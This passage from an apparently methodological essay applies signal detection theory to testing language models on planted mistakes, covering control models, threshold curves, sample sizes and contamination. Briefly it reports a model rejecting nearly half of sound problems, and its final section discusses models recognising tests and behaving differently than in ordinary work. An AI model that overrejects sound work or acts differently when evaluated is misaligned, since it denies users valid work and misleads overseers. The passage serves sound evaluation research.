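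8. **Train a control model.** It should start from the same model and get the same amount of ordinary training on the same problems. A second control trained on harder problems would show whether any benefit comes from difficulty alone.

The share of flawed contexts in the test matters less when a language model sees each context in a new conversation, because it has no memory of the others and can't adjust to how often it finds a flaw, as people who search bags or mammograms do. One hit rate H and one false-alarm rate F are then enough to calculate the model's share of right decisions at any flawed share p as pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). An agent that works through many contexts in one session could adapt as it goes, so developers should test agents on sessions with different flawed shares.

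Token limits can distort a comparison. When the limit in one part of *Self-Correction Bench* was raised from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's success with mistakes in the user's message rose from 77.5% to 93.8%, while its success with the same mistakes in its own turn rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%. A low limit would penalise a model that starts again more heavily than one that repairs a single step.

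Another useful check is whether a model could pass the test without understanding the material. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) ran this check on ProcessBench. On flawed solutions to its easiest problems, guessing from the position of the steps found the first mistake at most 19% of the time, no better than chance. Two small language models that read the solutions found it about half the time, so they were not just guessing from position.

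Outside researchers can't run the full protocol on many commercial models, because the companies don't allow prefilling. They could put the contexts in the user's message instead, but the large blind spots in Self-Correction Bench suggest that the results would differ. The developers are in the best position to run the full protocol.

### Tracing a curve by moving the threshold

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate give a single point, and calculating d′ from it assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. To avoid this assumption, a tester can vary the model's threshold, measure both rates each time and plot one against the other. If models A and B produce the same curve, the training only moved the threshold. If B's curve is higher, B catches more mistakes at the same false-alarm rate and so is better at telling mistakes from correct work.

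When the two bell curves do have equal width, the points satisfy

z(H) = d′ + z(F)

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. For model A, the formula predicts that a lower threshold which led it to override 24% of sound contexts would also lead it to override 80% of flawed ones. Those are model B's rates. If the measured line has a different slope, d′ changes with the threshold, and the area under the original curve (AUC) is a better summary.

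The simplest way to vary the threshold is to use a series of prompts that range from "trust this work" to "look for errors", though a prompt could also affect how well the model reasons. A tester can also have the model estimate the probability that each context is flawed, and then apply different cutoffs to the estimates. But the model's estimates may not match its behaviour, as with the engineering problems marked "solved". A third way is to have the model continue each context 20 times and score the context by the share of continuations that override it. This measures behaviour directly but takes more compute.

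A tester with access to a model's internal states can adjust them directly. Phan and colleagues took the difference between models' states during recovery from a planted mistake and their states after correct reasoning, then added it while the models looked for errors in ProcessBench. This raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about five points, and subtracting the difference lowered it. For Qwen3-4B, adding the difference also slightly reduced accuracy on sound solutions, as a lower threshold for reporting errors would.

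### How many contexts a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sound contexts each model needs is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 680 contexts. A change from 50% to 55% would need about 1,560, because rates near 50% vary more by chance.

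These figures assume that each model gets its own contexts. If both models get the same ones, only the contexts to which they respond differently matter. With s as the share of such contexts, the number falls to about

n = 7.85 × s / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the models respond differently to 15% of the sound contexts, about 470 sound contexts are enough to detect a five-point difference. Measuring the hit rate equally well takes a similar number of flawed contexts. Sampling many continuations of the same context makes a model's score on that context more precise, but doesn't replace more contexts.

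Detecting a difference in sensitivity also requires a large test. With 500 flawed and 500 sound contexts, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.1 for each of the two models in the example. The smallest difference in d′ that the test could reliably detect would then be about 0.36, which corresponds to about five points of balanced accuracy at a neutral threshold.

Most of the matched tests are much smaller. Yang and Wang point out that a score of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to 98%, so their test of problem solving couldn't rank the best seven models. Even the critic's perfect score on 12 defects is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. Tests this small can reveal a large failure, such as gpt-oss-120b's rejection of nearly half of the sound problems, but they can't show that a model's false-alarm rate has stayed within five points of where it was.

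### When a model recognises the test

A model may have seen the test problems during training. If it remembers that an answer is 18, it can replace a planted 20 without finding the mistake, or accept a sound solution without checking it. Both make its judgement look better than it is.

New problems are the best protection against remembered answers. Phan and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of a public benchmark and found that models still recovered silently from planted mistakes, so memory doesn't fully explain that result. Silver and colleagues used altered versions of public problems. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from changes to its own openings in 90% of the original problems and 80% of the altered ones, while the other six models showed no clear drop. R1 may have remembered some answers, but with roughly 100 problems in each set, the difference could also be chance.

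A model could also recognise the type of test even if it hasn't seen the problems before. After training on thousands of planted mistakes, it may treat any half-finished solution as an exercise in finding a mistake. It would then object more readily to both flawed and sound contexts. This could leave d′ roughly correct but would make c a poor guide to how suspicious the model is in ordinary work. The opposite error is also possible if a model has learned that tests penalise false alarms and so objects less readily in tests than in ordinary work.

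To reduce this problem, testers can hide the contexts in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did when they added mammograms to a hospital's normal workload. A coding agent could be given a real project in which a colleague's earlier change is usually right but sometimes wrong. Testers can also search the model's reasoning for remarks that it is being tested and compare its two rates with and without those cases. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The sound contexts it changes in real use are the most direct evidence of overcorrection.
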